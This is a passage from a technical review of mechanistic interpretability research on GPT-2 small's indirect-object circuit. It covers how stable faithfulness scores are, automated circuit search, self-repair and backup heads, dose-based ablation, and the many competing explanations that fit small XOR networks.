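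Wang and colleagues also used the proposed algorithm to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good support for the algorithm because the prediction could have failed, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

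### How far the scores move

The 87 per cent score depends on choices largely unrelated to which heads are in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit under other reasonable settings. Replacing individual connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score. With averages as replacement values and the positions that the original study specified, the median went well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Scores were generally lower when the replacement values came from random three-name sentences instead of averages, or when heads were replaced at every position in the sentence. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

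The circuit's margin as a percentage of the model's also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after the percentage is taken. Suppose the model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 per cent. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they took the percentages first. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

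Miller and colleagues compared seven studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same settings. They don't think one setting is right for everything, because the replacement value helps to define the task. A replacement value of zero also deletes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still does the task must include the components that work this out. An average over three-name sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They confirmed in tiny models with built-in circuits that the correct set of connections changed with the replacement value.

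The choice of replacement value can also change how good the hand-made circuit looks. Li and Janson compared it with circuits found by a computer search. With average, resampled or different-name values, the search found circuits with fewer connections that did 84 to 85 per cent less damage to the model's output. With optimised values, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less damage. By the first comparison, the researchers missed most of what mattered, but by the second, they came fairly close to the best possible circuit.

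### Automated searches

Researchers found the 26 heads by hand through a long series of experiments, and many later papers have tried to automate the search. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, feed-forward layers, input and output. One program, ACDC, tests them one at a time and drops each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. A faster method, attribution, estimates the effect of every removal from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A third method gives each connection an adjustable setting between "keep" and "replace" and tunes all the settings together. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, found that attribution and the adjustable settings worked best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB gained most by combining several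 methods and by filtering out components whose measured effect was unstable.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calculated the importance of connections exactly, without the gradient shortcut, for GPT-2 small on this task. The values still varied from one sentence to another, so the circuit depends on which sentences the researcher uses. The cut-off for including a connection turns small fluctuations into different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced this instability with a new attribution method. Across four samples of 1,000 sentences, its circuits overlapped more than those of an established method and were about as faithful.

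*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the broadest test so far of whether two competent analysts would reach the same explanation of the same model. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the search method, replacement value, scoring measure and size limit, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and 44 per cent mainly in the late ones.

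The 4 per cent figure overstates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can share at most 5 per cent with one of 200, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. In a fairer comparison, between circuits of equal size, two searches disagreed on a short description of the circuit 27 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for random sets of connections. So the searches find something real about the model, but an analyst who ran one search once would have little reason to trust the particular connections it returned. Mahale also found that the replacement value and the altered sentences it came from accounted for most of the variation in circuit size.

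A high faithfulness score also isn't enough to decide which circuit to trust. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new examples. For one of the methods, with zero as the replacement value, choosing the better-scoring circuit in such pairs lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

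These programs return a list of components or connections, but working out what each one does still largely requires people, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Researchers have begun giving this step to AI agents, but the indirect-object circuit is now too well known to test them reliably. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups from memory and credits the work to Anthropic, although its authors were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

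### Other models, other sentences and wrong answers

The main roles have held up well. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the same groups in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with minor differences. It also found that part of the circuit copies an item from a list of options, even when the options aren't people in a sentence about giving, so the "name mover" heads have a broader role than moving names. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) split the model into finer units than heads and largely agreed with the original account, but found differences between sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary".

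Wang and colleagues pooled sentences that put the repeated name first with sentences that put the right name first. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scores higher when the repeated name comes first. Results from a much larger model suggest that the two orders may need different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on sentences with the right name first scored 0.87 on those sentences and 0.54 on the other order, where 1 means matching the full model. A circuit found on the other order scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the two orders. Averaging over both orders can hide such a difference.

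A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small chooses a name should choose the wrong name when the model does, which happens on fewer than 1 in 100 sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the hand-made circuit, with averages as replacement values, agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Automated circuits agreed with the model on between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the sentences it got wrong, even though their searches had aimed to match the model's outputs rather than the right answers.

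The model may make some errors by such a narrow margin that any small disturbance would reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, and the gap on this task remained. They then searched for heads that the hand-made circuit had left out, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on the right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same size did worse.

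In one sentence that they traced, the right answer was "Sara", but GPT-2 small chose "Courtney". The original circuit answered correctly. Restoring the omitted heads changed the queries that the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads received, and the circuit then made the same mistake as the model. The heads in the original circuit still performed their published roles, but heads that the faithfulness test had allowed the researchers to ignore determined where the Name Mover Heads attended.

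## GPT-2 small and later models: when other parts make up for a removal

Removing the three Name Mover Heads barely lowers GPT-2 small's margin. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets these heads' outputs to zero and measures how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin before and after the removal.

| | Intact model | Name Mover Heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Mover Heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
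| Eight Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The feed-forward layers contribute too, so the heads' figures don't add up exactly to the margin.)

If nothing else had changed, the margin would have fallen to about 0.05. It fell by only 0.28 because the other heads together added almost 2.3 more than before. Researchers call this recovery self-repair. About half of it came from the backup heads, and the rest from heads outside that group.

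Removing all eleven name-copying heads at once lowered the margin by 1.30. This is 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head separately, which was 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect. The name-copying heads therefore compensate for one another when only one is removed.

### Heads that suppress a likely word

Part of the recovery comes from the two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what 10.7 does in ordinary text.

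Early layers often raise the score of a word that has already appeared, such as "love" in "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

The researchers checked both halves of the description in the head's weights. For 96 per cent of the vocabulary, if the running sum favours a word, the head draws more strongly from that word than from any other. For 85 per cent, when the head draws from a word, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They then removed everything the head does except these two things, and the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output. They could not say exactly when the head acts strongly or weakly.

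This role also explains some of the self-repair. When the Name Mover Heads raise the score of "Mary", 10.7 lowers it. Without them, 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in the names task to 10.7 and 11.10, almost all of it through copy suppression.

The backup heads instead raise the score of a name they draw from, and they draw less from a name that the Name Mover Heads have already copied. When the Name Mover Heads are removed, the backup heads draw more from "Mary" and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues traced this influence through the weights, but couldn't establish which part of the Name Mover Heads' output the backup heads respond to. The predicted word itself had little effect on the backup heads.

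### Self-repair in ordinary text

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B and found that later layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single attention heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the fall in the correct word's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

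"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many later heads, in models of several sizes and families, and traces some of it to the scaling step just before the final scores. In that step, the model divides the running sum of its components' outputs by a number proportional to the sum's length. Removing a head usually shortens the sum a little, because the components tend to push in similar directions. Suppose the right word's score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2 per cent smaller. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

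This rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero changed the divisor more than other replacement values did. In some cases the right word's score rose after they removed a head that had been raising it.

A few units in the feed-forward layers also did part of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later unit, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. If an experimenter removes the head, the unit stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though the head directly contributed 1. Different units did this on different texts. For one head, no unit was among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

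The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

They also found that the backup heads copy names in ordinary text while the Name Mover Heads are working. Copying names is therefore closer to these heads' general role than "backup", which describes what they do in one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers do the same kind of job, each reducing whatever error the earlier layers have left in the running sum. A later head would then copy a name whenever an earlier head had not yet done so. In support of this, the backup heads copied names when given the running sum that the Name Mover Heads normally receive. But previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to have substitutes, so the idea can't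 cover every component.

### Removing a part after others have gone

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and testing them all would still miss larger groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes a known set of heads and identifies which of the remaining heads then matter more than they did before. This is a narrower approach than the Shapley value, which averages over every group.

The method has four steps:

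1. Remove one candidate head from the intact model and record how the scores of all the words change.
2. Restore it, remove the three Name Mover Heads, and record the new scores.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The size of a change is the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. Suppose the intact model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and a removal lowers the score for "Mary" by 1 without affecting "John". The size is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. If the removal lowers both scores by 1, the size is 0, because an equal shift doesn't change the probabilities.

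With 141 candidates, this takes 283 runs through the test sentences, plus one run of the intact model. Each result combines the candidate's interactions with the three removed heads singly, in pairs and all together, without separating them.

The researchers also proved that some measurements of the intact model can't identify a backup, however accurate they are. A simplified version of their example has a main part, a backup b and an unconnected part n. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and the output is

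output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the main part works and 0 after its removal. In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. The backup and the unconnected part have the same activation. Removing either one does nothing, and so does changing either one slightly. Any importance score calculated from those three facts must give b and n the same value. Once the main part has gone, the output equals b, and removing b takes it from 1 to 0.

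The proof covers only measurements of one part at a time, not wiring. In this example, a wiring diagram would distinguish the two parts, because n has no connection to the output.

### How well the method found the known backups

The researchers ranked the 141 candidates and checked where the eight documented backup heads ranked. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5.

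| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the Name Mover Heads, without subtracting its effect in the intact model | 0.758 |
| Conditional removal | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the Name Mover Heads are present. Even with it, only four of the documented backups ranked in the top eight heads, and about six ranked in the top twenty.

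Several controls make it unlikely that the method just picks out heads that respond to damage. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal most resembled that of the Name Mover Heads, matching them on the fall in the margin, the disturbance to the output and the position of the heads in the model. Conditional removal with these sets scored only about 0.40. Holding the final and earlier rescaling steps at their normal values raised the score for the real set to 0.983, so rescaling had been adding noise. The method still scored 0.909 when it ranked only heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the documented backups are.

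To check that the backup heads account for some of the repair, the researchers removed the Name Mover Heads and held the backup heads at their usual outputs so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, although the random results varied widely.

Researchers could also find the backup heads from recordings of the intact model if they chose the right measure. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the Name Mover Heads scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended, at the end of the sentence, to the correct name scored 0.96, but choosing that measure requires already knowing what a name-copying head does.

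Conversely, the method requires a list of the main heads to remove. It still scored 0.94 with an incomplete list of just one Name Mover Head, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. The method's ranking of GPT-2 small's heads agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researchers also removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, then used the method to choose ten more heads to remove. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but in three of them, removing the next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the heads the method chose.

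### Removal as one dose among many

All these experiments compare a working part with a missing one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this comparison creates the appearance of self-repair. According to the paper, the later parts that seem to respond to a loss were already opposing the removed part in the intact model, and removing it releases them.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as they judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two units, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

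They put every possible replacement value for a core unit on one scale:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the unit's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner, m is their midpoint, and v is the value the experimenter sets. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, m is 4. Leaving the unit at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4, which carries no information about which statement the model received, gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1.

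Setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. This removes the signal that the statement is true and inserts a signal for "false" stronger than the one the false statement would have produced, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. For another pair of statements, with activations of 5 and 4, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −9. Setting the same unit to zero on every statement therefore gives each statement a different dose, none of which the experimenter chose. Using the average activation is better, since its doses centre on 0 when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it still produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude on individual pairs.

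Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later part contributes to the right verdict at each dose. With the core held at the dose, they gave the later part the value it would take on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the part was working against the right verdict. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose

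"Own" is what the part contributes when the core gives no information, and "gain" is how strongly the part depends on the core. A part with negative gain is a counterweight, and one with positive gain is a relay.

### One line with numbers

In the Qwen model, a unit in layer 27 (number 13033) has an own value of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16.

| Dose | Core's state | Contribution by the line | Measured on true and false statements |
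|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95 | −2.86 and −2.88 |
| 0 | No information | −1.79 | |
| −1 | Value from the partner statement | −1.79 + 1.16 = −0.63 | −0.50 and −0.51 |

In the intact model, this unit works against the right verdict by almost 3 points. When the core's signal falls to neutral, the unit's contribution rises by 1.16, so it still works against the verdict, but less strongly. An experimenter who compared only those two states would see the unit make up for some of the loss and might call it a backup. According to the line, the unit would start to help at a dose of about −1.5, which is outside the range of the core's normal activations.

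The straight line holds only over a limited range. At a dose of −7 it gives a contribution of +6.3 for this unit, but the measured values were +4.1 and +4.7.

### How much the dose account covers

Ahmad and colleagues looked for later parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The core could affect 81 of these. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

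The count of 68 shows that these parts depend on the core, but not that the dependence is linear. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line to each part's contribution at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at one half and minus one half. The typical error was 9 per cent of the part's range, and the lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line was more accurate, with about a sixth of the squared error. The contributions therefore change smoothly and almost in proportion to the dose, but as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't establish that the relationship is a straight line rather than another smooth curve.

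If the gain exists before any removal, there should be signs of it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues calculated, without running the model, how well the pattern that a core unit adds to the running sum matches the weights of each later part. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the gain was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen.

These correlations are strong for a calculation from the wiring alone, but they concern only the order of the gains. The match doesn't give a gain's value or show whether a part is a counterweight or a relay. The match also tracked the size of each part's effect in the intact model about as closely as the gain, so it may indicate a part's general importance to the verdict.

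Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the parts they checked. This is consistent with the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda found, because replacing one signal with another doesn't necessarily shorten the running sum the way deleting a signal does.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task, with the answer measured at a single word, and from parts chosen because their weights favoured recognisable words. Ahmad and colleagues therefore tested the account on GPT-2 small's names task, for which other researchers had chosen the heads and described their roles. They used pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, treated heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and measured the ten circuit heads in the two layers above.

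| Head | Group in the original circuit | Gain | Followed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
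| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

(Ahmad and colleagues list 11.6 as a backup head. It isn't among the original eight, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* also found signs that it acts as one.)

Seven of the ten heads followed the line, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the largest gain, as copy suppression predicts, since the head lowers a name's score more when earlier heads have raised it more. Head 11.10's response was curved because it depends on the core largely through 10.7. Including 10.7 in the core made the response almost straight.

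The account is less certain for the backup heads. Their gains are at most about a seventh of head 10.7's. The difference between head 10.10, which passed the test, and head 10.6, which didn't, is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. All ten heads passed under a different method of setting the reference values.

### A reserve or a counterweight?

When conditional removal detects a large increase in a head's importance, the head could be a reserve, which does nothing while the main heads work and switches on when they fail. It could also be a counterweight, which responds to the main heads all the time.

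In the example from the proof, the backup contributes 1 − q to the output when the main part is at strength q. This is a straight line with an own value of 1 and a gain of −1. In the intact model q is 1, so the two cancel and the backup appears to do nothing. At q = 0.9 it already contributes 0.1. A part can therefore look dormant and still have a constant gain, and an experimenter who weakened the main part slightly would notice the gain without removing anything.

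Weakening the main heads by degrees should distinguish the two. A reserve's contribution would stay flat until the main heads had lost a certain amount of strength and then rise. A counterweight's contribution would start to rise at once and continue steadily. The researchers behind *Conditional Co-Ablation* ran an experiment of this kind, reducing the Name Mover Heads' outputs in quarters. At each step they measured how much further the margin fell when they removed a backup head:

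| Share of the Name Mover Heads' output removed | Average further loss from removing a backup head |
|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| All | 0.104 |

The loss grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no sign of a threshold. This fits the counterweight explanation better than the researchers' description of the heads as dormant backups.

However, the figures are averages over eight heads and many sentences. If each head switched on abruptly, but at a different point in each sentence, the average would still rise smoothly. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 small have the same weakness, since each combines 300 pairs of sentences. A better test would follow one backup head in one sentence while weakening the Name Mover Heads in small steps, then repeat this for many sentences and compare the curves before averaging them.

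Strengthening the Name Mover Heads slightly would be another test. A counterweight's contribution should keep falling, while that of a reserve that is already off should not change. Neither study's series of doses went above the normal value.

Head 10.6 is a good candidate for both tests because the two studies disagree about it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the head's direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when the three Name Mover Heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of those heads and found no reliable response in 10.6. One possible reason is that the third Name Mover Head was still working. Another is that exchanging "Mary" for "John" changes which name the main heads copy, but they still copy a name. If 10.6 responds to whether an earlier head has copied any name, it would respond to the removal and not to the exchange.

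Ahmad and colleagues say that their account doesn't cover parts that have almost no gain in the intact model and become active only after a removal, and that their results don't rule out such parts. Head 10.6 could be one of them, or it could be a counterweight to something that their dose scale doesn't vary. Weakening all three Name Mover Heads together, without exchanging the names, would show whether 10.6 responds steadily or only after a threshold.

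## Small networks: several explanations that all pass the tests

GPT-2 small has too many parts for anyone to remove them in every combination, so when two studies disagree about one of its heads, perhaps nobody has run the deciding experiment yet. In a network of seven neurons, researchers can try every subset of the parts, so missing experiments need not explain a disagreement. If removal, signal tracing and a wiring diagram are together enough to settle how a network works, they should settle it in a network this small.

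In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic functions. Their main example computes XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. The researchers searched for explanations both by starting from a circuit and looking for the roles of its parts, and by starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for its place in the network.

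### From a circuit to its roles

Méloux and colleagues ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. The researchers then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They picked a cut-off, counted activations above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked whether the results matched a gate acting on the neurons before that neuron. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 labellings each that passed this check, 45,543 in total.

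Only one of the sealed box's 27 possible designs was the real one. In the small network, the investigator can see everything, and the 45,543 labellings are competing summaries of the same known numbers.

The paper lists full details for another XOR network. One of its circuits has 24 labellings, some of which contradict each other about two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q. The reported cut-offs imply that P's activation has three levels:

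| Inputs | P's activation | P with a cut-off of −0.003 | P with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P is a NAND gate with the low cut-off and a NOR gate with the high one. Q's activation has three levels in the same order, so Q can also be either gate. One labelling makes P the NAND gate and Q the NOR gate, and another swaps the two gates. The rest is the same in both labellings. A neuron in the next layer is 0 only when the NAND gate gives 1 and the NOR gate gives 0, which happens when exactly one input is 1, and the output neuron reverses that value.

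Both labellings fit the recorded activations on all four inputs. They describe the same algorithm but give P different roles, partly because Méloux and colleagues allowed only two values per neuron. P behaves more like a count of the inputs that are 1, and a label with three values would have fitted it with no need to choose a cut-off.

Running the network on 0, 1 with P's activation replaced by the one it has on 0, 0 would separate the two labellings. If P is the NAND gate, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the answer should stay at 1. If P is the NOR gate, its value changes from 0 to 1, so the answer should change to 0. The search for labellings used removal, recorded activations and the connections, but no swaps of this kind.

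The totals also count many explanations that barely differ. The search didn't require a circuit to be as small as possible, so a perfect circuit with one harmless connection added could count as a separate circuit. Some labellings differ only in what the output neuron would do with a combination of values that never occurs.

### From an algorithm to its place

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from formulas to neurons. They wrote 56 formulas for XOR using AND, OR and NOT, and looked for neurons that might carry each formula's intermediate values. For example, the formula (a OR b) AND (a NAND b) has the intermediate values a OR b and a NAND b.

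This search did use swaps, in the form of activation patching. To test whether a neuron carries a OR b, the researchers patched its activation, made the matching change in the formula and compared the two answers. The share of swaps on which network and formula agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. In the main example, they tested two formulas and found 159 placements that scored 100 per cent. In the network with P and Q, they tested all 56 formulas, and four passed, with 12 placements in total.

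Swaps narrowed down the possible explanations considerably. All 12 placements put a NAND b, or its opposite, in Q. If the paper numbers the neurons the same way in both of its lists, this favours the labelling in which Q is the NAND gate. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers made the swaps in the whole network, whereas the labelling describes a circuit running on its own.

Two placements of the formula above remain. Both put a NAND b in Q, but one puts a OR b in P and the other puts it in the layer's third neuron, R. They are equally simple and both score perfectly, yet they cannot both be complete. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0, where the answer is 0, and copy in R's activation from a run on 0, 1. If R carries a OR b, the answer should change to 1, and we know it does because that placement passed every swap. But if P alone carried a OR b, changing R would make no difference.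 The same argument works with P and R exchanged.

Both neurons therefore help determine the answer, and each explanation is wrong about the neuron it leaves out. The score doesn't reveal this mistake because it tests only the neurons that an explanation includes.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. A larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

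### How much work the map does

The swap test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if every change to a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the matching change inside the network. A map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables determines which changes match. In the XOR search, the map assigned neurons to variables directly. A more flexible map first recodes a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The researcher replaces some of these numbers with the corresponding ones from another run, undoes the recoding and runs the rest of the network.

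Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the recoding can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. The activations of every layer still identify the input exactly.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
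4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the type of network behind language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training. The third may fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The result is possible because the map itself can compute the algorithm. If a layer stored only a serial number for each sentence, a map could use that number to look up the sentence, compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, and turn a changed variable into whatever activations make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. Every swap would then produce the output the algorithm predicts, even though the network itself does nothing resembling the algorithm.

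The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights on the names task from GPT-2 small. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex enough map, it matched models with random weights on 100 per cent of swaps. An untrained model has no method of choosing names, so the match must have come from the map. Training a map doesn't always produce a match. In a small network that compares pairs of items, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item matched on only about 50 per cent of swaps, probably because the maps were too small.

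Restricting the maps restores some of the information. A linear map can only rotate a layer's activations, so a variable may be spread over many neurons but must lie along fixed directions. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. In the comparison network, complex maps did equally well in every layer, but linear maps did well in the early layers and much worse in the third, so their scores also helped locate the variable.

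Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but couldn't justify the restriction formally. Some concepts don't seem to lie along fixed directions, and linear maps would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may do part of the task. Testing on new inputs gave a clearer result. The complex maps failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones.

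Even with suitable maps, an explanation either satisfies strict causal abstraction completely or fails. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to reason about an explanation that covers only part of what a network does.

### Networks with a built-in circuit

Counting the explanations that pass shows that the tests are lenient, but not how often a standard method picks a wrong explanation. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer in advance. This is possible with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights.

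Compiled weights don't look like those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains new networks to copy the compiled ones. Training rewards a network when swapping a component's activation has the same effect as swapping the corresponding value in the program. Training also penalises influence from components outside the circuit. The collection has 86 small transformers, most for tasks such as counting and sorting.

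Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended this collection in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and reran the established search methods on 16 of the networks. The median true circuit contained 5.7 per cent of a network's connections. The table gives the median results when each method could keep at most as many connections as the true circuit.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Kept connections that were right | True connections found |
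|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes them one at a time | 71% | 56% |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of each removal from gradients | 60% | 59% |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients at several points between two inputs | 58% | 58% |
| Subnetwork Probing | Tunes a keep-or-replace setting for each connection | 50% | 47% |

All four methods missed at least four in ten of the true connections. They look far better on a more common measure, the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one, where ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all scored at least 0.96. But a method can score this high and still rank several false connections above a true one, because false connections are much more numerous. If a network has 262 connections and 15 are true, a true connection that outranks 97 per cent of the 247 false ones still has about seven false ones above it.

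When the methods could keep a tenth of all connections, EAP-IG typically found every true one, but fewer than a third of those it kept were true. Such a list can therefore help an analyst decide where to look, but it isn't the circuit itself.

Redundancy explains some of the errors. Suppose two connections each carry a signal of 1 into a component that outputs their total, capped at 1. ACDC removes one, which doesn't change the output, so it drops that connection. Removing the other would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit gives the correct output but has only half of the true connections. EAP measures the effect of a tiny change while both signals are present, so it scores each connection zero and may drop both. EAP-IG also measures at points where the signals are weaker, so it gives both a nonzero score. Tan and colleagues show more generally that a single score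 per connection can't express how one connection's effect depends on another connection into the same component.

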